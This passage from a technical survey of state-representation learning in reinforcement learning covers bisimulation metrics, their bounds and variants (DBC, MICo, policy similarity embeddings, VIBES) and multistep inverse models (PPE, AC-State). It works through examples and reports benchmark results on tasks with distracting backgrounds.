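|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t) / (1 − c).

In the example, the value differences are 10 between B and C, 9 between A and C, and 1 between A and B. Dividing the three distances by 0.1 gives exactly these numbers, so the bound is as tight as it can be.

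The proof tracks value iteration, the standard procedure for computing optimal values, alongside the updates of d, with both starting from zero. In each round, the difference between two states' values is at most the reward gap plus γ times the gap in expected next value, for whichever action makes this sum largest. The transport cost bounds the second gap because the distance d between two states is at least their difference in value, once both are on the same scale. The condition on c ensures that d does not discount the future more heavily than the values do.

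A second bound applies when an algorithm groups states approximately, merging those within ε of a chosen seed state. The optimal values in the smaller MDP are then off by at most 2ε / ((1 − c)(1 − γ)). With ε at 0.01 and both c and γ at 0.9, the bound allows an error of 2 on values between 0 and 10. With c and γ both at 0.99, which is closer to common practice, it allows an error of 200 on values that cannot exceed 100, so it guarantees nothing.

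### The link to causal ancestors

The first view's theorem for block MDPs shows that observations are bisimilar if they agree on every causal ancestor of reward. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, also argue in the other direction, claiming that the groups formed by bisimulation correspond to the causal ancestors of reward and that an encoder whose distances equal the bisimulation metric carries information about all of them. If they are right, bisimulation would serve both views and would find the causes of reward without comparing environments.

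The proof treats the state as a list of variables. Changing a variable that is not an ancestor leaves present and future rewards unchanged under every sequence of actions, so the distance between the original and changed states is zero. The distance can be positive when an ancestor changes, because that can alter present or future reward.

The word "can" makes the second part imprecise. Suppose the robot and the ball are on a floor without walls, and reward depends only on the gap between them. Both positions are ancestors of reward. Shifting both objects one metre to the right changes neither the rewards nor what follows, so bisimulation merges the original and shifted states. An encoder could keep only the gap and match the metric perfectly. Bisimulation therefore preserves what the ancestors jointly imply about reward, which may be less information than the ancestors themselves contain.

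The gap matters for the task-transfer theorem that Zhang and colleagues draw from this result. According to the theorem, the encoder will also work for a new reward function if the new reward depends only on ancestors of the old one. They expect an encoder trained for walking to work for running, because both rewards depend on forward velocity and whatever contributes to it. They note that it will not work for picking up objects, because it ignores objects, which do not affect the walking reward. The encoder may also fail in the floor example if the new reward is for standing on a fixed mark. That reward depends only on the robot's position, which was an ancestor of the old reward, but the encoder may have kept only the distance to the ball.

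Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the representation will be robust to spurious correlations. This is true of the exact metric, which compares every pair of possible states, but an agent can compare only the states it meets. If the robot's video always starts at its first frame, the agent never sees frame 300 while the robot is still far from the ball. The exact metric assigns a distance of zero between that combination and the same robot position with any other frame, but the training data contain no example from which an encoder could learn this.

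### Dropping the maximum over actions

The maximum over actions makes the metric pessimistic. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives an example with two states. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step and action b leads to a dead end. In the other, the two actions swap roles. Both states are worth 10, since the agent only has to choose the right action in each. But the metric compares action a in one state with action a in the other, and because one succeeds and the other fails, the distance is 1, the largest possible. Lax bisimulation, an earlier variant, matches each action with the most similar action in the other state, which gives a distance of zero here, but it still depends on actions that no sensible agent would choose. With continuous actions, such as motor settings, computing the maximum is also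 intractable.

Castro therefore defines the distance relative to a policy π. Let R^π(s) be the average reward in s when π chooses the action, and P^π the resulting distribution over next states. On the same scale as before,

d^π(s, t) = (1 − c) · |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + c · W(P^π(· | s), P^π(· | t); d^π).

In the example, a policy that chooses correctly earns 1 at every step from both states, so their distance is zero. A similar bound holds for the value of π instead of the optimal value. Most losses used to train deep networks are based on this on-policy metric, because an agent can estimate it from the actions it takes.

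As an agent learns, its policy changes, and the metric changes with it. Distances under the exact metric only grow as they are updated from zero, whereas a better policy can bring two states closer together. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the policy first converges to an optimal one, and the distances then converge to the metric for that policy.

Even then, the on-policy metric may depend on noise. Luo and colleagues prove that it does not if the policy gives the same action probabilities whenever the task state is the same. An optimal policy doesn't always meet this condition. Their counterexample requires a state with two equally good actions that have different immediate rewards.

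The wallpaper example can supply one. Add a state D with two actions. "Take" pays 0.9 and leads to C. "Wait" pays nothing and leads to a new state E, which pays 1 once and then leads to C. With γ at 0.9, both actions are worth 0.9, so a policy that takes on red and waits on blue is optimal. Its distances are

d^π(E, C) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

d^π(D on red, D on blue) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

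The exact metric compares "take" with "take" and "wait" with "wait", and gives a distance of zero. However, an encoder that matches the on-policy distances has to record the wallpaper's colour. The policy can then keep using the colour, and the reward does not penalize this.

This counterexample does not show how often the problem occurs in practice. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind many of these agents, gives a bonus for randomness in choosing actions. Its exactly optimal policy would choose "take" and "wait" with the same probabilities on both colours, so the counterexample would disappear. A policy still in training is not guaranteed to do this, and any response it has to the video affects the distances its encoder learns.

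Luo and colleagues' result also weakens the causal theorems. Zhang and colleagues prove the task-transfer theorem using the formula with the maximum over actions, but they train with the on-policy distance. That distance can depend on a variable that is not an ancestor of reward, as it does on the wallpaper for D. It can also fail to reflect an ancestor that affects reward only through actions the policy never takes, and a new task may require those actions.

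### States of different decision processes

The metric so far compares states within one MDP. Transfer from a simulator to a real robot, or between two rooms with different floors, requires comparing states across MDPs. An older approach put both sets of states into one large MDP and applied the ordinary metric there, which made the analysis awkward and the computation larger. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between a state s of the first MDP and a state t of the second directly:

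d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(t, a)| + γ · W(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | t, a); d) ].

They give the reward gap a weight of 1, so with γ at 0.9 the distances are ten times those above. They prove that the distance is the same in both directions, that going through a third MDP never makes it shorter, and that it bounds the difference between optimal values in the two MDPs. Suppose B's reward is 1 in the first room and 0.9 in a second. The distance x between the two versions of B satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.9x, so it is 1. Their values are 10 and 9, so the bound is again exact.

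The result most relevant to generalization concerns copying a policy from the first MDP to the second. A mapping f assigns each state t of the second MDP a state f(t) of the first, and the agent in t acts as it would in f(t). The most value it can lose compared with an optimal policy is

2 / (1 − γ) × the largest distance between t and f(t) + (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) × the policy's largest loss in the first MDP.

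If the rooms differ only in wallpaper and f pairs matching states, the first term is zero, so an optimal policy for one room is also optimal in the other. The bound loosens quickly when the rooms differ in other ways. In the room where B's reward is 0.9, the largest distance is 1, so the bound allows a loss of 20 even though no state has a value above 9. The true loss is zero because there is only one action to choose.

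Tao and colleagues tested the bound on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, running 100 trials for each of nine discount factors. The bound held in every trial, while an earlier measure of the distance between MDPs sometimes fell below the actual loss. They also halved the older bound on the error from merging states, by comparing the original MDP with its merged version. Estimating the distance from samples can still require a lot of data. With 20 states, γ at 0.9 and reward gaps of up to 1, their formula requires about 600 million samples for every state-action pair to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee and fewer samples may suffice, but problems with image observations have far more than 20 states.

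Nearly all of Tao and colleagues' bounds divide by 1 − γ, so they become infinite without discounting. The metric's equation also stops determining a unique distance, even within a single MDP. For B on red and B on blue, it becomes x = x, which every number satisfies. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) resolves this by defining the distance as the outcome of a two-player game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there, trying to expose a difference in reward. A matcher replies with an action in the other state and chooses how to pair up the possible next states. The challenger scores the difference in reward, and play continues from the new pair.

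The game gives the original metric if the matcher must copy the challenger's action, and lax bisimulation if the matcher can choose any action. The distance between the two wallpapers is zero because the challenger never scores. B and C are infinitely far apart because the challenger scores 1 at every step. Zurek and colleagues identify the MDPs in which such distances are finite, and construct one-way distances that stay finite even in some MDPs where the ordinary ones do not.

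## Training networks to respect bisimulation

Computing a bisimulation metric exactly requires a list of states and the probability of every transition, and an agent that learns from camera images has neither. The usual substitute is to train the encoder so that the distances between its outputs roughly satisfy the metric's equation on the experience the agent has collected. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2020 with an algorithm called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). Most later methods fix flaws in DBC or replace one of its parts.

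### How Deep Bisimulation for Control works

The agent keeps a memory of past steps, each consisting of an observation, an action a, a reward r and the next observation. In each training round, DBC draws a batch of steps, shuffles a copy of the batch, and pairs each step with the one in the same position in the copy. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the encodings of two paired observations, the loss is

( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W₂(P̂(· | zᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(· | zⱼ, aⱼ)) )²

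The first term is the distance between the encodings, the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The other two terms form the target, which follows the on-policy metric with a weight of 1 on the reward gap. P̂ is a learned dynamics model that predicts a probability distribution over the next encoding. Training treats the encodings inside the target as constants, so the loss moves the distance towards the target rather than the reverse.

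A Wasserstein distance normally requires solving a transport problem for every pair. DBC avoids this by making the dynamics model output a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and by using W₂, a version of the distance based on squared costs. For two Gaussians there is then a simple formula:

W₂² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Σᵢ^½ − Σⱼ^½‖²

If the two predictions have the same spread, W₂ is just the distance between their means.

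Suppose two encodings are 3 apart, their rewards are 1 and 0, and the predicted means of their next encodings are 2 apart with equal spread. With γ at 0.9, the target distance is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and the loss is (3 − 2.8)² = 0.04, so training moves the encodings slightly closer together. Two images that differ only in the video behind the robot have the same reward. If their encodings and their predicted next encodings are both 2 apart, the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Once both distances fall to 1.8, the target becomes 1.62. The target keeps shrinking towards zero, so the encoder gradually stops representing the video.

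DBC updates the policy, the encoder and the dynamics model in turn, because Zhang and colleagues found a single combined loss less stable. It trains the policy with soft actor-critic, and the critic's errors also train the encoder, as in an ordinary agent.

### Video backgrounds and highway driving

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with plain backgrounds, with coloured circles drifting behind the robot, and with natural videos. They compared it with four baselines:

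- SLAC, which learns a model that reconstructs the images.
- DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and future encodings.
- A version of DBC with a reconstruction loss in place of the metric loss.
- A version of DBC with a contrastive loss, which trains an encoder to tell matching inputs from mismatched ones.

SLAC generally scored highest on plain backgrounds. When the circles appeared, DBC kept its score while the other methods' scores began to fall. On videos, DBC did substantially better than the others. Since two of the baselines share DBC's architecture, the metric loss clearly beat reconstruction and contrast in this setting. It is less clear whether the metric loss beats having no extra loss, because these baselines did not include plain soft actor-critic.

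DBC also transferred to some new conditions. Agents trained with circles in the background worked with natural video backgrounds without further training. An encoder trained on walking and then frozen supported new policies for standing and running. The second result fits the task-transfer theorem, though the three tasks use the same body and similar rewards.

The driving test did include plain soft actor-critic. A simulated car had 1,000 time steps to drive as far as possible along a highway with 20 other vehicles, using five roof cameras that together covered 300 degrees. The reward was the distance covered, minus penalties for collisions and steering. After 100,000 training steps, DBC drove 179.0 metres on average, plain soft actor-critic 123.2 and DeepMDP 106.7. DBC also steered the least, but DeepMDP's crashes were less severe, with an average intensity of 1,958, against 2,673 for DBC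 and 4,604 for soft actor-critic. Each method had only three training runs, and the standard errors of 7 to 11 metres are for averages over 100 episodes, so they may understate how much the results would vary with new training runs. Zhang and colleagues remark that soft actor-critic did surprisingly well for a method with no special representation loss.

### Encodings that explode or collapse

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, point out that DBC departs from the theory by measuring distances between current states with one formula and between future states with another, using W₂ where the proofs use W₁, and relying on a learned dynamics model instead of the true one. The existing proofs that a unique metric exists therefore don't cover DBC. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also trace two practical failures, one to the learned model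 and the other to the on-policy metric itself.

In the first failure, the distances between encodings grow without bound. Under the true metric with a reward weight of 1, no two states can be further apart than the largest possible reward gap divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. Distances learned with a predictive model can exceed this limit. If the model always predicts next encodings 1.2 times as far apart as the present ones, then even with equal rewards the target is 0.99 × 1.2 ≈ 1.19 times the present distance, so the encodings keep spreading. This happened to DBC in a version of the cart-pole task with rare rewards. The fix is to scale back any encoding or prediction that falls outside a ball whose diameter equals the limit.

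Collapse is the opposite failure, and a perfect dynamics model would not prevent it. Until the robot first touches the ball, every reward is zero, so the exact on-policy distance between any two states is also zero. An encoder that maps every image to the same point therefore has zero metric loss. But a policy using this encoder cannot tell where the ball is, which makes the first reward harder to find. The older metric avoids this problem because it takes a maximum over all actions, including those the agent has not tried.

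Rare rewards cause a milder version of the same trouble. When transitions are deterministic, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that

average distance between states = average reward gap / (1 − γ).

If 1% of states give a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, two randomly chosen states have different rewards about 2% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the average distance is then about 2, compared with 50 if half the states gave that reward.

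Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add two training signals to counter this. One gives the agent a bonus wherever its dynamics model predicts badly, which encourages exploration and also creates differences in reward. The other is an inverse model, which predicts the action from two successive encodings and so stops the encoder from discarding information about what the agent controls. The inverse model is taken from the third view, since bisimulation does not require an encoder to predict actions.

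The repairs worked on small problems. In the cart-pole task, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong shrank the range of rewarded angles to 1% of its usual size and appended random numbers to the state. Plain soft actor-critic solved the task without the random numbers but failed with many of them, while the normalized method with the exploration bonus succeeded both times. In a task that requires driving an underpowered car up a hill, every method without the bonus failed, as did DBC with the bonus but without normalization. On two image-based robot tasks, the full method did much better than DBC with and without videos. Compared with plain soft actor-critic, it learned slightly faster with videos and did about as well or slightly worse without them.

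Another attempt to prevent collapse, *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026), replaces observed rewards with the outputs of a learned reward predictor. The paper proves that this prevents total collapse, in which all distances become zero, if the predictor's errors vary randomly. However, random errors do not indicate which states the encoder should keep apart.

Even with normalization, a learned metric still depends on an accurate dynamics model. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong bound the value error that can result when an agent merges states using such a metric. With γ at 0.99, their bound allows a value error of 198 from a dynamics error of 0.01 alone, although no value can exceed 100. Discounting the future more heavily in the metric than in the return reduces the sensitivity to dynamics error but makes the metric more short-sighted. This worked surprisingly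 well in their experiments.

### Distances from sampled transitions

Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, removed the dynamics model altogether. They replaced the best transport plan with independent sampling, so the distance between observations x and y is

U(x, y) = |r_x − r_y| + γ · average of U(x′, y′),

where x′ and y′ are independent draws of what follows each observation under the current policy. Two steps from memory already supply both rewards and both next observations, so the agent can compute a training target from them directly. U is also the value function of an imaginary process that runs two copies of the environment side by side and earns the difference between their rewards. Standard algorithms for learning values can therefore learn it, with the usual guarantees when the states are few enough to list and the reward depends only on the state.

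A state can therefore be at a positive distance from itself. Suppose an agent in state x receives a reward of 1 and then either stays at x or moves to a dead end y, with equal probability. Two independent copies that start at x may separate after one step, so U(x, x) is about 1.06 with γ at 0.9. Ordinary distances between vectors cannot represent this, since every vector is at distance zero from itself. MICo therefore splits U into two parts. The lengths of the encodings represent the self-distances, and the angle between the encodings represents what remains of U after subtracting half of each self-distance. This remainder is no longer guaranteed to be at least as large as the difference in value. In the example, x and y differ in value by about 1.8, but the remainder is 1.29. In randomly generated MDPs, Castro and colleagues found that the remainder still exceeded the value difference on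 average.

Adding the MICo loss improved all five agents that Castro and colleagues tried on 60 Atari games, with five runs each. On 12 robot tasks from the Control Suite, soft actor-critic with MICo did best. When they replaced DBC's loss with MICo and left the rest unchanged, DBC's performance rose to that of plain soft actor-critic. These tasks had no added distractors, so the result suggests that DBC's loss can hurt performance when there is nothing to filter out.

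SimSR, a method from 2022, measures distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between two encodings, so every encoding is at distance zero from itself and no two can be more than 2 apart. RAP, which Chen and Pan proposed the same year, aims to reduce the errors from replacing the exact metric with a tractable distance and then approximating that distance with a network.

In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed DBC, criticize on-policy metrics for comparing average rewards. In their example, the policy in one state chooses equally often between an action with a reward of 0 and action a₁, which has a reward of 1. In a second state, the action with a reward of 1 is a₂. Both states average 0.5, so the metric can merge them even though they call for different actions.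 The revised metric compares the rewards of individual actions before averaging, which gives a gap of 0.5 between the states.

This change matters less than it seems to. Comparing the first state with itself also gives 0.5, because two independent choices of action receive different rewards half the time. MICo's training target already contains this average, since it uses sampled actions. In practice, the new parts are a second network, which encodes an observation together with an action, and a learned weight that balances present rewards against the future. Although the weight is trained with the metric loss rather than the agent's return, removing either part usually lowered scores on the three tasks where Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried it.

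They added MICo and SimSR, in original and revised forms, to DrQ-v2, an agent that trains on randomly shifted images. On nine tasks without distractors, each original method scored below DrQ-v2 alone on seven. The revised MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and the revised SimSR on all nine. In the hardest version of a reaching task, the revisions raised MICo's score from 307 to 963 and SimSR's from 95 to 857, while DrQ-v2 scored 572. These are averages over three runs, and the DrQ-v2 scores come from an earlier paper. The results are good evidence that the original losses can harm learning, but they do not show whether the revised ones filter out distractions.

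### Comparing actions instead of rewards

States that call for the same behaviour can have different rewards. In the jumping task, an agent runs towards an obstacle and must jump at exactly the right distance from it. The position of the obstacle and the height of the floor vary between levels. An encoder that generalizes should treat two observations alike if the obstacle is equally far ahead, even if the agent has been running for longer in one of them. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the reward gap with a gap between optimal actions:

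d(x, y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ · W(P*(· | x), P*(· | y); d)

D measures how much the optimal policy's action probabilities differ between the two states, and P* gives the next state under that policy. A distance of zero means that the optimal behaviour from one state is also optimal from the other.

The encoder learns this distance through a contrastive loss. For each observation in one training level, the method finds the closest match in another level and pulls the two encodings together. It also pushes away the encodings of the other observations from that level, more strongly the less similar they are to the original observation. The resulting encodings are called policy similarity embeddings.

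Three agents learned by imitating optimal runs in 18 levels and were then tested on 268 new ones. All three trained on images altered by random filters, a form of data augmentation. In the "wide" split, most test obstacles stood between the training positions. In the "narrow" split, many stood outside the range of those positions. The table shows the percentage of new levels solved, averaged over 100 runs.

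| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation alone | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| With bisimulation distances | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| With policy similarity embeddings | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Using bisimulation distances in the contrastive loss made the agent worse. The loss then brought together states equally far from the start, which need different actions if the obstacles are in different places. The choice of loss for training the encoder also matters. With policy distances but a DBC-style loss instead of the contrastive one, the agent solved only 17.5% of the wide split. Without augmentation, the agent with policy similarity embeddings still outperformed other learning methods on the wide and random splits, but solved only 9.3% of the narrow one.

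The method needs a good policy in every training level before it can compute the distances, but this requirement is not very strict. In the jumping task, distances computed from policies that chose the wrong action 40% of the time worked almost as well as those from optimal policies. For the Distracting Control Suite, Agarwal and colleagues first trained policies for 500,000 steps with DrQ, another agent that uses shifted images, so the fairest baseline is DrQ starting from those policies. With two videos in training and 30 new ones in testing, policy similarity embeddings raised the walking score from 709 to 829, the running score from 219 to 282 and the cart-pole score from 689 to 753. The gains on the other three tasks were smaller, between 19 and 57 points. Only the background varied in these tests, while the robot's colour and the camera stayed fixed.

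### An adversary that sees the whole history

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, return to the bisimulation relation and train no distances at all. Their method, VIBES, modifies Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a model of the world and practise inside it. Dreamer's model has to reconstruct each image from its encoding, which rewards it for recording the video behind the robot. VIBES drops reconstruction and maximizes the average over experience of

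Σₜ [ log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(zₜ | everything before t) + log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ) ].

Here zₜ is the encoding at time t, which can depend on earlier images as well as the current one. The first term scores a dynamics model that predicts this encoding from the previous encoding and action. The second term scores an adversary, a separate network that makes the same prediction from all the earlier images, actions and encodings. The third term scores a reward model.

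Suppose the encoding contains the robot's position but not its speed. The adversary can infer the speed from earlier images, so it predicts the next position better than the dynamics model does. This lowers the objective, so training adds speed to the encoding. If the encoding contains nothing about the video, access to the video doesn't improve the adversary's predictions, because no part of the next encoding depends on it.

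The objective is highest when two conditions hold. Reward sufficiency means that, given the present encoding and action, the history provides no further information about reward. Dynamics sufficiency means the same for the next encoding. If Δ is the total amount of extra information that the history still provides, then with a perfect adversary

objective = C − Δ − M,

where C is a constant and M is the error of the dynamics and reward models. If some encoder can meet both conditions exactly and the data cover every history and action, the best solution groups histories into a bisimulation relation.

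An encoder can satisfy both conditions and still retain information about the video. For example, it can encode the video's frame number, because the dynamics model can predict the next frame number as well as the adversary can. Freed and colleagues state that their theory does not imply that distractors disappear, since an encoder that preserves the entire history is also sufficient. A bottleneck is meant to push the encoder to discard distractors. The encoder outputs a unit-length vector and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each entry. The noise makes very close encodings hard to tell apart, which limits how much the encoder can record. It also makes exact sufficiency impossible, so the bisimulation theorem describes an idealized limit.

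Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite with all three kinds of distraction. They trained each agent for 500,000 steps and then tested it with new videos. The first two score columns below come from their results. The last column averages the five tasks other than Reacher-easy, in which an arm must reach a randomly placed target.

| Method | All six tasks | Reacher-easy | Other five tasks |
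|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 655 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 542 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 | 599 |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 | 635 |
| VIBES with reconstruction | 417 | 360 | 428 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 266 |
| DBC | 68 | 89 | 64 |

HRSSM is another world model that uses bisimulation, and CoRe is trained with a contrastive loss. VIBES has the highest overall average, but much of its lead comes from Reacher-easy. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods focus on what the agent's actions influence, and so neglect the target in this task, which the arm cannot move. On the other five tasks, VIBES is only 20 points ahead of CoRe, whose scores come from an earlier paper.

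The three versions of VIBES show where its advantage over DreamerV3 comes from. DreamerV3 averages 277, and VIBES's architecture with reconstruction averages 417. Removing reconstruction raises the average to 606, and adding the adversary raises it to 701. Without the adversary, VIBES already matches HRSSM, and it is a self-prediction method with a reward model and a bottleneck, which is close to what the fourth view recommends. The adversary adds 95 points on average but almost nothing on Reacher-easy. Freed and colleagues expect it to matter least when the images fully reveal a state that evolves deterministically, because its score is then the same for every encoder.

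DBC scored only 68, even though it was designed to ignore video backgrounds. Its original tests did not combine video backgrounds with a moving camera and changing colours, so the two sets of results are consistent, but together they show how narrow the original success was.

In the manipulation tests, a robot arm had to lift a cube or turn a tap in front of photographs of real rooms, which changed between episodes but not within them. VIBES averaged 562 on the cube and 757 on the tap, while DreamerV3 averaged 607 and 851. With six runs each, neither difference was statistically significant. VIBES used 3.3 million learned parameters and DreamerV3 used 10.5 million. A smaller DreamerV3 with 0.7 million parameters scored 435 on the cube and 105 on the tap. Removing the adversary from VIBES made no significant difference on the cube, but it cut the tap score to 365 because two of the six runs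 never learned the task.

Freed and colleagues also found each image's nearest neighbours among the encodings from other episodes. For the cube, 41% of DreamerV3's neighbours shared the image's background, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% for an encoder that ignored the background completely. VIBES therefore filters out most but not all of the background. DreamerV3 keeps much more of it and performs just as well, so a representation full of irrelevant detail does not necessarily hurt an agent with enough spare capacity.

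On Reacher-easy, the neighbours often showed the arm and the target rotated together around the centre. Bisimulation allows the encoder to discard this rotation, just as it allows the robot's encoder to keep only the gap to the ball. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may therefore have to be relearned for a new reward.

### Planning with pretrained image features

*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) applies a bisimulation loss to planning without rewards. It builds on DINO-WM, a world model that learns to predict the next features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network. To reach a goal shown in an image, DINO-WM searches for actions whose predicted outcome has features similar to those of the goal image. A new background changes the features and can mislead the search. JEPA-Bisim adds a small encoder on top of the pretrained network and trains it with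 a DBC-style loss without the reward gap.

Without reward differences, every distance in the exact metric is zero, so the loss alone would push all encodings to the same point. JEPA-Bisim prevents this with a separate term that keeps the encodings spread out. That term leaves out the directions in which the pretrained features vary most, because those directions mainly reflect the background in the maze images that Toso and colleagues examined. Some of the method's robustness may come from this choice rather than from bisimulation.

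In a maze task with the original background, JEPA-Bisim reached the goal in 78% of episodes and DINO-WM in 80%. Across four new backgrounds and one set of moving dots, DINO-WM's success rate fell by an average of 21.5% relative to its starting level, while JEPA-Bisim's rose by 3.1%. Training DINO-WM on varied backgrounds reduced its drop to 7.8%. In a second task, the models pushed a block into position after training on only 1,000 samples. The changes reduced JEPA-Bisim's success rate by 7.8%, from 36% to about 33%, and DINO-WM's by 47.6%, from 48% to about 25%. Each condition had 50 episodes, so the final difference between the models is about four episodes per condition.

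## Third view: keep only what the agent's actions can affect

Bisimulation relies on reward to tell states apart, so it doesn't train the encoder to keep any information until the robot first touches the ball. The agent's actions provide a training signal from the first step. The third view uses these actions to find the part of the state that the agent can influence, and anything that changes what its actions do, such as a wall. Because training involves no reward, one encoder could serve many tasks.

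### Why predict actions instead of images

An agent without rewards could also learn by predicting the next image, but its encoder may then keep details that the agent's actions can't affect. Lamb, Islam and colleagues give the example of a divided highway in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. Cars on the far side cannot affect the agent's car, but they move predictably, so an encoder that records their positions makes better predictions. Appearance can also take far more capacity than the state that matters for control. When a 1993 video game was remade in 2019 with similar gameplay and new graphics, its file size grew from 8 MB to 5.8 GB.

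An inverse model takes two observations and predicts the action that the agent took between them. Suppose the agent went from observation x, with task part s and noise ξ, to observation x′, with task part s′ and noise ξ′. If the policy π that collected the data ignores the noise, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | x, x′) = π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a) · N / Σ_b [ π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, b) · N ],

where N = P(ξ′ | ξ) · q(x′ | s′, ξ′) and the sum runs over all actions b. The factor N contains everything that depends on the noise. It is the same for every action, so it cancels. The best possible prediction therefore depends only on s and s′, however regular the video behind the robot may be.

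The condition on π is important. If the robot that collected the data tended to move right whenever the video was bright, brightness would help predict its actions. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tested this with policies that depended on the noise to different degrees, and found that multistep inverse models could not learn to ignore noise that had influenced data collection. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) describes a similar weakness when distractors vary together with things the agent affects. It chooses actions at random to break the link.

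### Why one step is not enough

A one-step inverse model, which compares consecutive observations, ignores noise but can also merge states that the agent needs to distinguish. Lamb and colleagues show this with six positions in a ring. In a slightly extended version, the agent can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stay. Suppose the encoder merges opposite positions:

- group A contains positions 1 and 4
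- group B contains positions 2 and 5
- group C contains positions 3 and 6

A move from A to B is always clockwise, a move from A to C is always anticlockwise, and remaining in A always means "stay". The same pattern holds from B and C. The model predicts every action perfectly, so training does not force it to separate position 1 from position 4.

Looking two steps ahead changes this. From position 1, the agent can reach position 3 only by moving clockwise twice, and position 6 only by combining one anticlockwise move with one "stay". Its first action must therefore have been clockwise if it ends at 3, but not if it ends at 6. An encoder that merges 3 and 6 loses this information and predicts the first action less accurately. By symmetry, the same argument applies to the other two pairs.

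### Predictive Path Elimination

Efroni and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee, called Predictive Path Elimination (PPE). It assumes that every episode starts in nearly the same task state. A path is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, and the algorithm builds a list containing one path to each reachable task state:

1. Take the paths that reach the states at the previous time step and extend each by every possible action.
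2. Run these longer paths many times, choosing among them at random, and record the last observation each time.
3. Train a classifier to predict from that observation which path the agent followed.
4. Whenever the classifier gives two paths nearly the same probability on average, delete one of them, because both lead to the same task state.

Suppose there are four paths and the first two end in the same place. An observation from that place could have come from either, so an ideal classifier gives each a probability of 1/2, and the gap between them is zero. The average gap between the first and third paths is 0.5. The algorithm deletes one of two paths when the gap between them is below 5/8 divided by the number of paths, which is about 0.16 here. The classifier cannot use the noise to tell paths apart because the agent fixed its actions before seeing any of it.

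With S task states, A actions and H time steps, the number of episodes needed grows roughly as S²A²H and does not depend on the number of noise states or possible images. This result requires the task part to be almost deterministic. With 100 states and 20 time steps, its transition probabilities may differ from those of a deterministic model by at most 1/8,000 in total. The classifier must also be flexible enough to represent the ideal predictions.

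Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a combination lock, in which the agent has ten actions at each step and a wrong choice rules out the main reward. The observations included random bits that changed slowly over time. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. PPO with an exploration bonus solved only the 5-step and 10-step locks, while plain PPO, Deep Bisimulation for Control and a one-step inverse method failed even at 5 steps. In a separate test of how well each encoder identified the task state, adding noise hurt the one-step inverse method only slightly but severely hurt a contrastive method that learns to tell real transitions from fake ones. This matches the theory that the one-step method ignores noise but fails because it merges states.

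### AC-State and its bottleneck

PPE needs a reset after every episode, which few real robots can have. Lamb and colleagues' method, AC-State, can learn from a single uninterrupted stream of experience. It trains an encoder f and an action predictor to minimize the average of

−log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k),

where k is a random number of steps between 1 and a maximum K. The model predicts only the first action of the k, which is enough for the theory and easier than predicting them all.

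An encoder that copies the whole image also minimizes this loss, because the predictor can ignore irrelevant details. AC-State therefore searches for the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those that minimize it. It approximates this with two bottlenecks. The first adds noise to the encoding and penalizes the information that gets through, and the second replaces the result with the nearest entry in a limited list of codes.

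Lamb and colleagues prove that the ideal version recovers exactly the controllable state under these assumptions:

- The controllable part has finitely many states and changes deterministically.
- The agent can get from any controllable state to any other within D steps, which excludes irreversible events such as a robot getting permanently stuck.
- The data cover every controllable state and action.
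- The policy that collected the data ignores the noise.

AC-State was tested on a real robot arm that moved among nine positions, with walls blocking some moves. A television, flashing lights, toy birds and passing people were in the background. The training data were 14,000 random moves, recorded over six hours. The table shows how accurately a second network predicted the arm's position from each encoding, and how far the learned transition probabilities were from the true ones.

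| Training method | Position accuracy (%) | Transition error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AC-State | 99.8 | 0.5 |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8 | 16.6 |
| Contrastive | 33.1 | 66.1 |
| Predicting the next image | 21.3 | 76.4 |
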